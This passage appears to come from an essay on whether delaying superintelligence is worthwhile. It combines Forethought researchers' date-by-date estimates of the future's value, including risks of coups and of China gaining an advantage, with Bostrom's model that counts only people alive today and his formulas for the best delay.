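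Someone who still refuses the gamble should think that any free and prosperous future is already close to the best. Changes in values then matter less, as long as the future remains free and prosperous. If a liberal future is worth 0.90 and a somewhat less liberal one 0.85, the loss is 5.6 per cent, and a delay that raised S from 0.80 to 0.85 would be barely worthwhile.

### An attempt at real estimates

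Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) contains one of the few attempts to estimate how Q changes with the date. Two researchers, Mia and Will, estimated how valuable the future would be without an AI takeover if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes nearly all resources, that no other catastrophe occurs, that people with good enough values have power, and that reflection and bargaining between different values do not go badly wrong.

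| Date of full automation | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which does not change her ranking.) Will's estimates are much lower mainly because he thinks few people, even after reflection, would have values that lead to a near-best future. Since only proportional changes matter, the two agree more than they seem to. Both expect a better future if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, by 29 per cent on Mia's figures and 54 per cent on Will's, and a worse one if it is automated in 2045 than in 2035.

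The 2027 date does badly because AI might then improve so fast that a few people could take over before anyone reacted. Mia puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 per cent for 2027, 10 per cent for 2035 and 7 per cent for 2045. The 2045 date does badly mostly because of China. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10 per cent for 2027, 30 per cent for 2035 and 50 per cent for 2045. If China does gain one, she thinks the chance that extreme concentration of power follows is about half.

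If we combine these figures with the illustrative curve for S, starting in 2027, an eight-year delay is better than none on both sets of estimates. Waiting another ten years would be a mistake, because Q would fall by about 5 to 6 per cent a year while S rose by less than 1 per cent. Compared with no delay, an eighteen-year delay lowers the value of the future by about a fifth on Mia's published figures and raises it by about 16 per cent on Will's.

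However, a deliberate delay may not bring the same benefits as a late arrival. If AI arrives in 2045 because it was hard to build, it will probably also progress more slowly once it arrives, and much of the benefit Forethought sees in later dates depends on that slower progress. A ban on training would not make AI any harder to build, and if the ban ended in the abrupt jump that Belrose fears, the risk of a sudden takeover by a few people might not fall at all. China's growing share of chips and models would count against a delay in either case, unless the delay also restrained China.

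The estimates are also uncertain. Mia calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and the two researchers write that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on another day. They first expected later dates to be better, and changed their minds partly because they had underrated the importance of China. They wanted to help people decide where to direct their efforts, not to recommend a date. Perhaps the most useful result is that Q could rise for some years and then fall, which assuming a constant rate of decline would rule out.

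### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom reaches much shorter delays than most people who worry about the distant future, because his 2026 model counts only people who already exist. On his figures of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, about 2.5 per cent of them die in each year of delay. If superintelligence arrives after T years, the expected remaining life of a person alive today is

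40 × (1 − e^(−T/40)) + e^(−T/40) × S(T) × 1,400.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the years gained. The best delay T satisfies S′/S = 1/40 − 1/(1,400 × S), which is about 2.4 per cent a year. This is the same stopping rule as before, with deaths during the delay in place of worsening values. With the illustrative curve for S, the best delay is 1.9 years even if values never change.

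Bostrom assumes instead that research cuts the risk by a constant percentage each year. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If people care 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, the best delay rises from the eight months in the table to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is again best not to wait. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and should usually prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable. If medicine slowed ageing before superintelligence arrived, fewer people would die during the wait and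 the best delay would be longer.

In Bostrom's model, the quality of life after superintelligence does not depend on the launch date. But people who live for 1,400 years would live under whatever regime was in charge, so worse values would hurt them as well as future generations. If quality of life fell by 0.5 per cent for each year of delay, the best delay on the illustrative curve would shrink from 1.9 years to 1.1. The argument from values therefore strengthens his case for speed, though deaths would remain by far the larger harm from delay.

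The main objection is to counting only existing people. One commenter pointed out that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The model also gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 per cent of people, which many would judge very differently. Bostrom defends this approach as one part of a broader moral view. Someone who gave weight both to existing people and to the distant future would choose a delay between the two answers. With the illustrative curve for S, and Q falling by 0.5 per cent a year only in the long-run calculation, that delay would be between 1.9 and 9.3 years.

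### Deciding as the evidence comes in

Developers can decide how long to delay as test results come in. In another version of his model, Bostrom lets them test a system repeatedly and launch it only when the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because some systems prove safe early.

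The same approach could apply to values. Suppose Q is equally likely to fall by 2 per cent a year or by 0.1 per cent. The best fixed delay is then about six years. People who discovered the true rate could end the delay after 2.8 years if it was 2 per cent, or after 17.3 years if it was 0.1 per cent, which would make the future about 3 per cent more valuable in expectation. But they would have to recognise the faster decline quickly. After 2.8 years Q would have fallen by only about 5 per cent, and the people best placed to notice might be the ones whose values had changed.
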